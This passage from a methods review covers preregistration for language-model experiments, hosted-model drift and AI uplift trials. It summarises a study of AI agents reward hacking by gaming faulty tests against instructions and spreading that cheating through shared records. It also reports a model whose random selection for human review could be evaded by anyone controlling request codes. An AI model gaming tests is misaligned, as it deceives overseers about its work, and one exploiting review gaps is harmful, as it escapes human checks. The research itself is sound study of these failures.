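Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, fit similar information into the eight short fields of AsPredicted, a free registration site. They add a rule for dropping a model if too many of its answers are invalid. Without this rule, a team could drop a model because it disliked the results and cite formatting errors as the reason.

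Most psychology plans have no close equivalent to the pilot history. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. Readers should know about these trials because the researcher may have picked the registered prompt for producing the expected result. The trials need not be misconduct, since a prompt usually takes some work to get right.

Researchers sometimes can't settle every detail before seeing some data. Vaccaro suggests a staged plan for these cases, in which the researcher writes rules before running the pilot for what its results will change. For instance, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context, and if it gets more than 90% right, the researcher switches to harder questions from a reserve set.

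A team can also register all 432 variants, commit to reporting every one, and state in advance how it will combine the results. Vaccaro names three possible rules. A specification curve orders the results from smallest to largest to show the whole range. Hierarchical pooling uses a statistical model to estimate the average effect and how much it varies. With a worst-case summary, the team claims only as much as the least favorable variant supports. The choice of rule can change the conclusion. If users' stories got higher ratings in 400 variants and there was no difference in the other 32, the average would support the claim of flattery, but the worst case would not. The plan also has to account for the overlap between variants, because a test that treats them as 432 independent experiments will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

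In a many-team study of model behavior, each team can write and register its own prompts before seeing any other team's results, while the organizers register the models and the rule for combining the answers.

### Objections to registering cheap experiments

Horton and coauthors argued, in the version of the paper that Vaccaro quotes, that preregistration works for traditional experiments because their high fixed costs discourage researchers from searching through variants. At a dollar a run, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro argues the opposite, that if cost no longer limits the search, something else must, and a public commitment can. Medical researchers already register reviews of existing studies, even though anyone can re-analyze published results repeatedly for almost nothing.

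Horton's argument is more persuasive for research that uses models to learn about people, which is the kind Horton had in mind. In that research, a simulation works like a pilot or an economic theory, and Horton says that its results still need confirmation from real people. The researcher can then preregister the human experiment. A claim about how a model behaves usually has no second stage, so a version of the experiment that got its result by chance can be published without a confirming test.

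In a 2026 revision of the paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning acknowledge that researchers can "prompt hack" and propose two remedies. The first is to repeat each experiment with many versions of the prompt. In an experiment on whether it is fair for a shop to raise prices, they changed the temperature and the context, and translated the prompt into other languages and back into English. Translation helps because it changes the wording in ways the researcher does not fully control. The second remedy is to publish all the code, so that anyone can rerun the experiment for a few dollars.

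Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces the final version of an experiment but leaves out the earlier ones. Reviewers could test other variants themselves, but they are short of time and would have to pay for the runs. Baumann and colleagues add that once a study is finished, a manipulated analysis is nearly impossible to tell from an honest one. Still, cheap reruns are an advantage over psychology, where a skeptic needs months and new participants. Researchers can easily provide both code and a registered plan, which solve different problems.

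The objection that researchers can explore first and register afterwards is harder to answer. Thomas and colleagues think this defeats ordinary preregistration, because anyone can run a released model as often as they like before writing the plan. Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and the attestation, but concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie in both. Lying on a dated public record is at least riskier than saying nothing, especially if the researcher also has to share the raw answers.

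Even honest researchers can seem to confirm a fluke if they rerun a pilot prompt on the same model version. A psychologist who finds an effect in a pilot can recruit new people, and a fluke will probably disappear in the new sample. Rerunning the prompt draws from the same range of answers, so if the pilot result came from an odd interaction between that wording and that version, the confirmatory run will show it again. The team therefore needs something new in that run, such as fresh stories, prompts from people who have not seen the pilot, or a model that did not exist when the team registered its plan.

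Some researchers also worry that compulsory registration would discourage the accidental discoveries that have taught the field much about models. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still report a surprise if they label it exploratory, and can then test it in a registered follow-up. Because of the low price that Horton cites, a researcher who works with models can usually afford this second experiment, while a psychologist may not be able to.

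### Two studies with plans fixed in advance

Two papers from late 2026 show how far researchers have applied these ideas. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code tailored to them, and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

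When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbors' work, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

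Vaid also tested whether cheating carries over to new problems, with mixed results. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

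The experiments also show that results depend heavily on the choices in Vaccaro's catalog. In the first round of the team experiment, before agents could see any teammate's work, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. The choice of model mattered just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A researcher who had registered only that model would have concluded that cheating does not spread.

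Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's own repository. It fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Vaid dated and explained any later amendments. The protocols did not cover one of the paper's most striking results, that across ten comparisons the odds of cheating were 119 times higher for agents that had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planned this pooled analysis after the experiments, though before fitting the first pooled model, and treats the tests within each experiment as the confirmatory ones. A second method of pooling gave 63.4. The pooling plan dropped any set of runs in which no agent cheated in either condition. This is common because such data give no usable odds ratio, but it removed the one model whose agents did not cheat even after seeing an accepted cheat.

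In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked whether agents can choose at random. In one task, agents had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random and send them to a human reviewer. Each request carried a long random code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked 9 of 1,008 requests, close to the 1% target, but its picks depended on the codes. It picked five of the six requests whose codes, read as numbers, were in the lowest 1% of the possible range. The codes of the other four picks had unusually low values in their last four characters. Anyone who knew the pattern and controlled the codes could avoid review.

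Ezaki and colleagues noticed the pattern in the last four characters only after seeing the data, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on new requests. The prediction failed, as the model picked only 3 of 48 requests that fit the pattern. The rule about the whole code held up. Among 1,008 further requests, the model picked 17 of the 18 in the lowest 1% and none of the others. Vaccaro recommends testing surprising findings this way, and here the test ruled out a false lead within the same paper.

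Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions in advance across their studies, each with a rule for deciding whether it had come true. They list all 89, including the 21 that failed, and say that they did not register their plans externally. Vaid calls the 17 experiments preregistered, but the procedure was much the same, since in both cases the researchers kept their plans private while they collected data. Neither study was preregistered if preregistration means publishing the plan beforehand.

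| What a reader may want to check | Vaid | Ezaki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is older than the data | Rests on Vaid's word; the protocols will come out with the published article | Rests on the researchers' word; the public archive leaves out the internal protocols |
| The reported tests match the plan | Not until the protocols come out | In part: the paper lists every prediction, but readers cannot compare the list with the original plans |
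| The numbers follow from the data | Not until the data and code come out | Yes, using the public trial records and analysis code |
| No runs are missing | The count of 20,111 agents leaves out pilots and failed sessions | The paper lists all paid runs, including pilots, but nobody outside can confirm that the list is complete |
| The model versions are identifiable | Configuration files, due with the article, fix the version of each OpenAI model | Only one of the six models had a dated name |

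Even after Vaid releases the protocols, their dates will be weak evidence, because the dates in a version history normally come from the researcher's own computer and the researcher can change them, whereas a registry's date comes from an outside party. The 21 failed predictions are indirect evidence that Ezaki and colleagues wrote their plans first, since a researcher who invented predictions afterwards would have little reason to invent so many failures. Registering a plan takes little effort, so readers should not have to rely on such inferences. Thomas and colleagues registered their plan on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, with the datasets, 11 configurations, parsing rules and thresholds for success, and anyone can compare it with their paper.

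A plan's registration date shows only that the plan existed by then. The team could already have run the same prompts on the same models before registering, unless the plan specifies a model that nobody could have run yet.

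## Choosing model versions, including ones not yet released

The choice of model limits what a team can conclude. The team testing whether chatbots flatter writers could pin one version of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is available to researchers through an API. It could download and keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published. It could also test a list of models, or commit to testing a model that hasn't been released yet.

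| Choice | What the result can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pin one hosted version | How that version behaved while the study ran | The developer changes or withdraws it |
| Archive an open-weight model | How that model behaves, which others can check years later | It may differ from the chatbots most people use |
| Test a planned list | Whether the effect appears across current models, and how much it varies | The models may be close relatives, and newer ones may behave differently |
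| Commit to an unreleased model | Whether the effect appears in a model the team could not have tuned its prompts to | If the effect is absent, nobody knows whether it was ever real |

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Pinning a version only works if the developer leaves that version alone. The best-known evidence of how much an update can matter comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested whether the March and June versions of GPT-4 could identify primes among the same 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Over the same months, the older GPT-3.5 improved from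 49.6% to 76.2%.

OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names, so this comparison was between known versions. But an undated name such as "gpt-4" points to whichever dated version the developer chooses, so a script that uses one can switch versions without any error message.

Even an exact model name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the researchers compared averages from neighboring 24-hour windows and flagged only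 large jumps.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models. A team that chooses an open-weight model for its stability but runs it through a hosting company may therefore get a less stable model than a closed one. No provider confirmed a change. Of the four they report contacting, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could affect an experiment. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), which proposes that companies test hosted models before relying on an update, cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

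Checking one endpoint every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, the check needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many companies, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents another low-cost test for outside users. A team can also resend a fixed set of prompts every day and compare the answers.

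Alternating the conditions also protects against model updates during the study. If the short-story team runs all the "my story" prompts one week and all the "stranger's story" prompts the next, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for flattery. Alternating the prompts means an update affects both conditions about equally.

### What developers promise about old models

Providers eventually retire hosted versions, even those that never change. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version to follow on 23 October. Outsiders can therefore no longer repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison through the standard API.

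OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months' for specialized variants, unless it must withdraw a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Preview models may get only two weeks. The six months' notice is not guaranteed in practice, since OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

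Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose version name is dated September 2025, stopped working on 30 November 2026. Sixty days is short for a many-team project. The ChatGPT reproduction trial described earlier held its events over nine months.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights (the internal values) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back, but gives researchers no right to use it. Anthropic says it withdraws models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but researchers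 can still request API access to that model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, and the newest version of its API no longer accepts the setting at all. A plan that fixes the temperature at zero cannot be carried out as written on these models.

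Vaccaro encourages researchers who use hosted models to archive every input and output. Others can then rescore the answers after the model is no longer available, but they cannot ask it anything new. New questions remain possible with an archived open-weight model, as long as the team keeps the model file and the software and runs both on machines it controls.

A planned list of models protects against a different problem, which is that one model may be unusual, like the one that never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Vaccaro asks researchers to name every model in advance and report the results for all of them. The list should include several developers, because versions from one company may share training data and methods. (How to treat such a list as a sample is a question for the section on pooling.)

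### Preregistering for the next model

A researcher who preregisters a list of existing models can still try them all before registering. To avoid this, Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher develop the procedure on current models, preregister it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. In their own study, Thomas and colleagues accepted general-purpose chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that appeared on OpenRouter after the registration. They excluded special-purpose models and those labeled mini, lite, nano or small. If several came out together, they used the earliest one listed. They retried each invalid answer once and dropped a model if more than half of its answers were invalid.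 They also recommend setting limits on price or minimum benchmark scores, and stating how to handle new model families. Their own registration was less precise in covering "mid-tier" models, since the six they later tested range from Gemini 3.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8.

The test of whether the protocol stops p-hacking used two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. A dishonest researcher might pretend that a diet program had started between the two days and hope that the models would pick the second day more often. There was no such program, and the second day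 actually had fewer calories about half the time.

The researchers tried 11 configurations of the prompt and settings on 20 models. Fourteen of the models were released before the researchers registered the study on 25 March 2026, and six were released after. One configuration added worked examples, another hinted that the second day was a follow-up with healthier food, and others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if at least 3% of the reviews came out as AI-written, or if the second day came out lower in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

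Let $H(m,c)=1$ if configuration *c* produces a hack on model *m*, and 0 if it does not. The mitigation rate is the share of hacks that fail on the next model with valid answers:

$$\text{mitigation rate} = \frac{\#\{(m,c): H(m,c)=1 \text{ and } H(\text{next}(m,c),c)=0\}}{\#\{(m,c): H(m,c)=1 \text{ and } \text{next}(m,c) \text{ exists}\}}.$$

For the reviews, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model (73.9%, 95% confidence interval 53.5% to 87.5%). For the diaries, 32 of 44 failed (72.7%, interval 58.2% to 83.7%). In the preregistered run, the first eligible model was Grok 4.20, released six days after the registration. Seven configurations had produced hacks on GPT 5.4, the model released just before it, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of pilot models, but using GPT 5.3 as the earlier model would have given a similar result, five failures out of five.

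Thomas and colleagues also simulated researchers who try to beat the protocol. The mitigation rate was still at least 60% when these researchers chose the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With one developer's models considered at a time, the rate was at least 50%, though the numbers were small.

The protocol adds little delay. A researcher registering on a random day between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model, with a median of 10.3 days. The longest gap between releases was 49 days, over the winter break. The wait would be longer under a narrower rule, such as one limited to Anthropic's Opus line. Anthropic appears to set its earliest retirement dates one year after release, which would put the 2026 Opus releases 42 to 70 days apart.

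### How much of the protection comes from the new model

Thomas and colleagues explain these results in two ways. The first is that models differ, so a configuration that hacks one often does not hack the next. The second is that the researcher has to commit before the next model exists. Their data support the second better.

The threshold for the diaries is low. If each of 100 answers has a 50% chance of favoring the second day, the probability of reaching 53 is

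$$\sum_{k=53}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.5^{100} \approx 0.31.$$

About 31% of configurations would therefore count as hacks by chance, and about 69% of these would fail in an independent repeat even if all the models were identical. The observed failure rate of 72.7% is barely higher. Thomas and colleagues chose the low threshold to catch small shifts, and note that a conventional one-sided test would require 59%. Only two of their 184 valid diary results reached that level.

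The comparison with coin flips is rough, because the models all read the same diaries and were often right about them. The researchers' results for each model and configuration give a better comparison, since they show how often a configuration passed the threshold on the next model after passing or failing on the current one.

| Result on the current model | Diaries: passed on the next model | Reviews: passed on the next model |
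|---|---|---|
| Passed | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Did not pass | 31 of 129 (24%) | 16 of 163 (10%) |

For the diaries, a hack's success on one model is almost no help in predicting its success on the next. Most of these hacks look like luck, and they failed to recur for the same reason that most configurations fail on any given model. The preregistered run is consistent with this, since about five failures out of seven would be expected anyway.

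The reviews give more support to the idea that models differ. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten reviews at a time, it labeled 11 to 13 of the 100 as AI-written, while the next model with valid answers labeled none. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But 88% of all the review results were below the threshold, so the hacks' 74% failure rate is not high. Configurations that had already produced a hack were more likely than the others to produce one on the next model.

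Changing the model may still have removed flukes that a simple rerun would have kept. Two of the diary configurations used the same prompt at temperature zero and differed only in top-p, a setting that limits the choice of next word and should have no effect at that temperature. Comparing them is close to running the same test twice on one model. Eight of the 12 hacks they produced had a match under the other setting, a much higher rate than the 27% that recurred on the next model. The numbers are small, but they fit the earlier warning that a fluke can survive a rerun on the same model and materials. New diaries would probably have removed such a fluke just as well as a new model did.

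Committing in advance protects against false findings, whether a pilot result came from luck or from a quirk of one model, because the researcher cannot select among answers that do not exist yet. Waiting for a newer model without registering would not help. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a hack, and a researcher who was free to search could have found it.

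Using new data or a new model does not remove a bias that many models share. The diary prompt with worked examples produced a hack on eight models, and five of those hacks recurred on the next model. A team can detect this kind of error only by comparing the models' answers with the truth or with careful human judgments.

A dishonest researcher could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that works. Registries make this harder, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes plans public after an embargo. A many-team study makes it harder still, because the organizers can register one plan for everyone. A researcher with early access to an unreleased model could also test prompts on it before registering, so the plan should require everyone to disclose such access.

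### When the effect is missing from the next model

Thomas and colleagues checked that the protocol does not hide real effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. An effect found on one model then appeared again on the next model about as often as it did when they measured the same model again on resampled diaries.

That is reassuring for research that uses a model as a measuring instrument. The calorie difference is in the diaries, so any competent model should find it. But when the claim is about the model itself, the next model may behave differently. If the short-story team finds flattery in one version and the developer then trains it away, the next version will show no effect, even though the original finding was correct. Similarly, a researcher who reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 could usually recognize primes would have seen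 the finding fail in June.

The team has to test both models at the same time on new stories to tell whether a finding was false or was true only of the older model.

| Older version | Next model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The finding is real and holds for both models |
| Effect | No effect | The finding is true of the older version only |
| No effect | Effect | The pilot finding did not replicate, and the new effect needs its own test |
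| No effect | No effect | The pilot result was luck or depended on the original stories |

The plan should include a direct test of the difference between the two models. A significant result on one and a nonsignificant result on the other can easily arise when the true effects are the same.

### A study that had to replace its models

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) shows why a plan needs a replacement rule. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a facility that made increasingly coercive demands on them, and instructed some or all of the agents to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people. Fukui scored each group on a dysfunction index that counted keywords for sexual content and protective speech, along with signs of private monologue.

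In an exploratory study with the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the index in English (an effect of −1.84 on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*) and raised it in Japanese (+0.77). Fukui then preregistered a study with the same model in 16 languages. The index fell in eight of them and rose or showed no effect in the other eight.

Another preregistered study tested whether the English and Japanese results held for other models. Fukui planned to use GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B, but the Qwen model was withdrawn from the API. Its first replacement failed a pilot check, so Fukui chose a second one, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Fukui recorded both substitutions in the public registration before collecting the main data. However, a rule for choosing replacements, written at the start, would have left no choice about which model came next.

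The pilot check was also unreliable. It required the instruction to increase protective language by more than 20%, based on three runs per condition. Both final models passed, but in the main experiment neither reached that level in either language. With so few runs, a model can pass by luck. The plan should therefore specify a larger check and what to do if a model passes it but fails in the main study. Fukui reported all the results and acknowledged that the instruction may not have influenced these models at all.

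In English, the index fell in all three models, although the result for Qwen was not significant. In Japanese, it rose only in Llama. Fukui concludes that the Japanese effect is specific to Llama, but the original finding could also have been due to chance, since it came from an unregistered study with a p-value of 0.038. The later study had only about a 72% probability of detecting an effect of that size, and it used a lower temperature. Running Llama again alongside the new models would have helped separate these explanations. Anyone with a copy of Llama can still rerun it, whereas OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

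### A sample eligibility and replacement rule

The short-story team could put the following in its plan. The numbers are examples.

1. The confirmatory model is the first general-purpose chat model that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI makes available to all API customers after the registration time. Models labeled mini, lite, nano, small or preview do not qualify, nor do models for special purposes such as coding or images. The time of listing on OpenRouter decides the order.
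2. Everyone involved declares any early access to unreleased models. Anyone who has used the confirmatory model before its release takes no part in writing the prompts.
3. The organizers ask the model to rate 100 practice stories without naming an author. If fewer than 90 replies contain a number from 1 to 10, they move to the next eligible model. They do not compare the ratings with the hypothesis.
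4. The temperature is 1.0. If a model does not accept this setting, all teams use its default and report the change.
5. The teams start within 14 days of the release and finish within 10 days. They use new stories, alternate the two conditions, and run the same stories on the pilot model, which the plan identifies by its exact version.
6. The organizers send a fixed set of test prompts to both models every day. If a preset threshold shows a change, or if a developer withdraws a model, the teams stop.
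7. If the teams have completed at least 80% of the planned runs on both models before the change, they analyze those runs. Otherwise they start again. The next eligible model replaces the confirmatory model, and an archived open-weight model named in the plan replaces the pilot model.
8. Nobody may replace a model for any other reason. The organizers publish the data from every model they tried. After two replacements, or after 180 days, they end the study and report whether a confirmatory test took place.

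The practice stories in the third rule have no named author so that the check doesn't measure flattery. If it did, the organizers could select models that flatter. Fukui's check came close to this problem because the protective language it looked for was also part of the index the study measured.

Running the pilot model again doubles the number of prompts, which costs little, but the model has to remain available. A team that registered in early December 2026 with Claude Opus 4.5 as its pilot model would have until 22 January 2027, when Anthropic plans to retire the model. A long gap between releases could use up that time. The archived model in the seventh rule is therefore worth including in the pilot, so that the team already knows whether it shows the effect.

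## Running trials with people while the AI tools change

A team that sends prompts to a model can start again on another version within days, but researchers who run trials with people rarely can, because their participants have already practiced the task and recruiting new ones takes time and money. The usual design is the uplift trial, which randomly gives some people access to an AI system and compares their results with those of people without it.

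*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a very small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to insert a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use ChatGPT and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical power, since participants differ so much in aptitude and motivation. Recruiting at many sites could provide enough participants for statistical power, but all the sites would have to study the same thing, which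 is difficult when the AI keeps changing.

### Three things that change together

The uplift at time *t* can be written as

$$U(t) = Y_{\text{AI}}(m_t, s_t) - Y_{\text{control}}(c_t),$$

where *Y* is a group's average performance, $m_t$ is the model version, $s_t$ is people's skill at using AI, and $c_t$ stands for the tools the control group may use. Alternating the conditions protects the short-story experiment from an update, but in an uplift trial an update reaches only the group with AI. The other two terms can change even if the researchers pin the model.

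In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials, in fields from biosecurity to education. Of the nine problems they describe, they consider only one specific to language models: the treatment can change mid-trial without anyone noticing. One interviewee designing a cybersecurity study saw a model start refusing far more requests, though its name hadn't changed, and could no longer get the earlier version.

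If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison can still be valid. As Paskov and colleagues explain, the trial then measures the effect of a changing system over a certain period instead of the effect of one model. An update is a bigger problem when some participants have the old version while others have the new one. A multi-site trial can easily create a similar problem if one site runs before an update and another after it, because the sites then differ in model as well as in place.

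Participants' skill with AI changes more slowly but affects the result just as directly. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift for a complete novice, but possibly much more for the same person after six months of learning to use AI. Some researchers therefore train all participants at the start. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, provisionally suggests training the control group as well, so that the groups do not differ in training.

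A control condition "without AI" can mean something different each year because AI keeps spreading into ordinary software. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had chatbots, and many search engines now use AI. Two trials with the same model could find different uplift because their control groups had different tools.

Long trials are the most likely to be affected by changes in AI tools. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, with or without AI. Four new frontier models came out in that time. There were signs that AI helped with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. Limited skill in using AI may be part of the reason, since 40% of participants never uploaded an image, which might have helped them find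 out what had gone wrong. METR proposes running such trials about every six months, or even continuously, with new participants joining as new models appear.

### METR's first trial with software developers

METR's trials show all three changes. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

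When the coin came up for AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it came up against AI, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They reported their own working time, usually recorded their screens, and earned $150 an hour.

Because the researchers randomized tasks instead of people, they could compare each developer's work with and without AI, and 16 people provided 246 tasks. Fixing the tasks before the coin flip also mattered. AI can increase the number of finished tasks or lines of code without increasing the amount of useful work, for example when a developer splits one job into several. The researchers measured time instead:

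$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1.$$

They estimated *S* at +19%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed. The 95% confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

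Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, many of them specific to this setting. They warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, and that later models might well speed up the same developers. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so the trial measured the effect of early-2025 models on people who were partly still learning the tool.

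### Why the second trial was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect was changing. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR now paid them $50 an hour. Task time changed by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%), with both intervals including zero.

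In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these data an unreliable signal of how much AI helps, mainly because more developers refused to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Others joined but held back tasks. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

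Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first 70, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. The coin flips are still fair, and the estimate is correct for the submitted tasks, but it badly understates how much time AI would save this developer overall.

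METR (2026) lists further problems. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they had trouble saying how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The finished work also sometimes differed in quality, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce equally good results.

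METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw numbers suggest, which is plausible given the missing developers and tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". But both intervals include zero effect, so the stronger conclusion depends on METR's reasoning about the missing developers and tasks, and on what participants told the researchers. In the first trial, participants' own estimates were wrong by 39 percentage points.

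In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the experiment's public data. The overall speedup was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall estimate to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favored a high number and did not present 20% as a best guess. The exercise shows that METR's explanation could account for a sizable gap, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can establish how large the gap was.

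### METR's later attempts

METR listed six other approaches, including surveys, tasks chosen by the researchers, and shorter experiments with higher pay, and has since tried several. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that it had multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far off the developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

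METR also got access to Anthropic's internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other teams therefore cannot repeat the assessment or check it properly.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes the most recent attempt, a pilot that returns to randomization. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

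In this design, nobody has to work without AI or can hold back a task, which removes the two main faults of the second trial. But it measures only how much better one model is than another, not how either compares with no AI, and it covers a single task. METR's survey and pilot used different measures, people and models, so their results (2 times and 1.8 times) can hardly be compared. Several teams could run such designs side by side on the same model version, as in a many-designs study, to find out how much the answer depends on the method.

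### What more sites would have changed

If METR had run its second trial at ten sites under the same protocol, the confidence intervals would have been narrower, but most of the faults would have remained.

| Problem in the second trial | Effect of adding sites with the same protocol | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide confidence intervals | Narrows them | More participants |
| Developers refuse to work without AI | Each site loses its keenest AI users | Randomize those who refuse between two AI models |
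| Developers withhold tasks | Each site misses the tasks where AI helps most | The organizers assign the tasks |
| Lower pay discourages people | Repeats the problem wherever the pay is the same | Raise the pay, or vary it at random to measure its effect |
| Several agents run at once | Repeats the timing errors | Record active time, or allow one task at a time |
| Tasks without AI remain unfinished | Repeats the bias | Set a deadline and score every assigned task |

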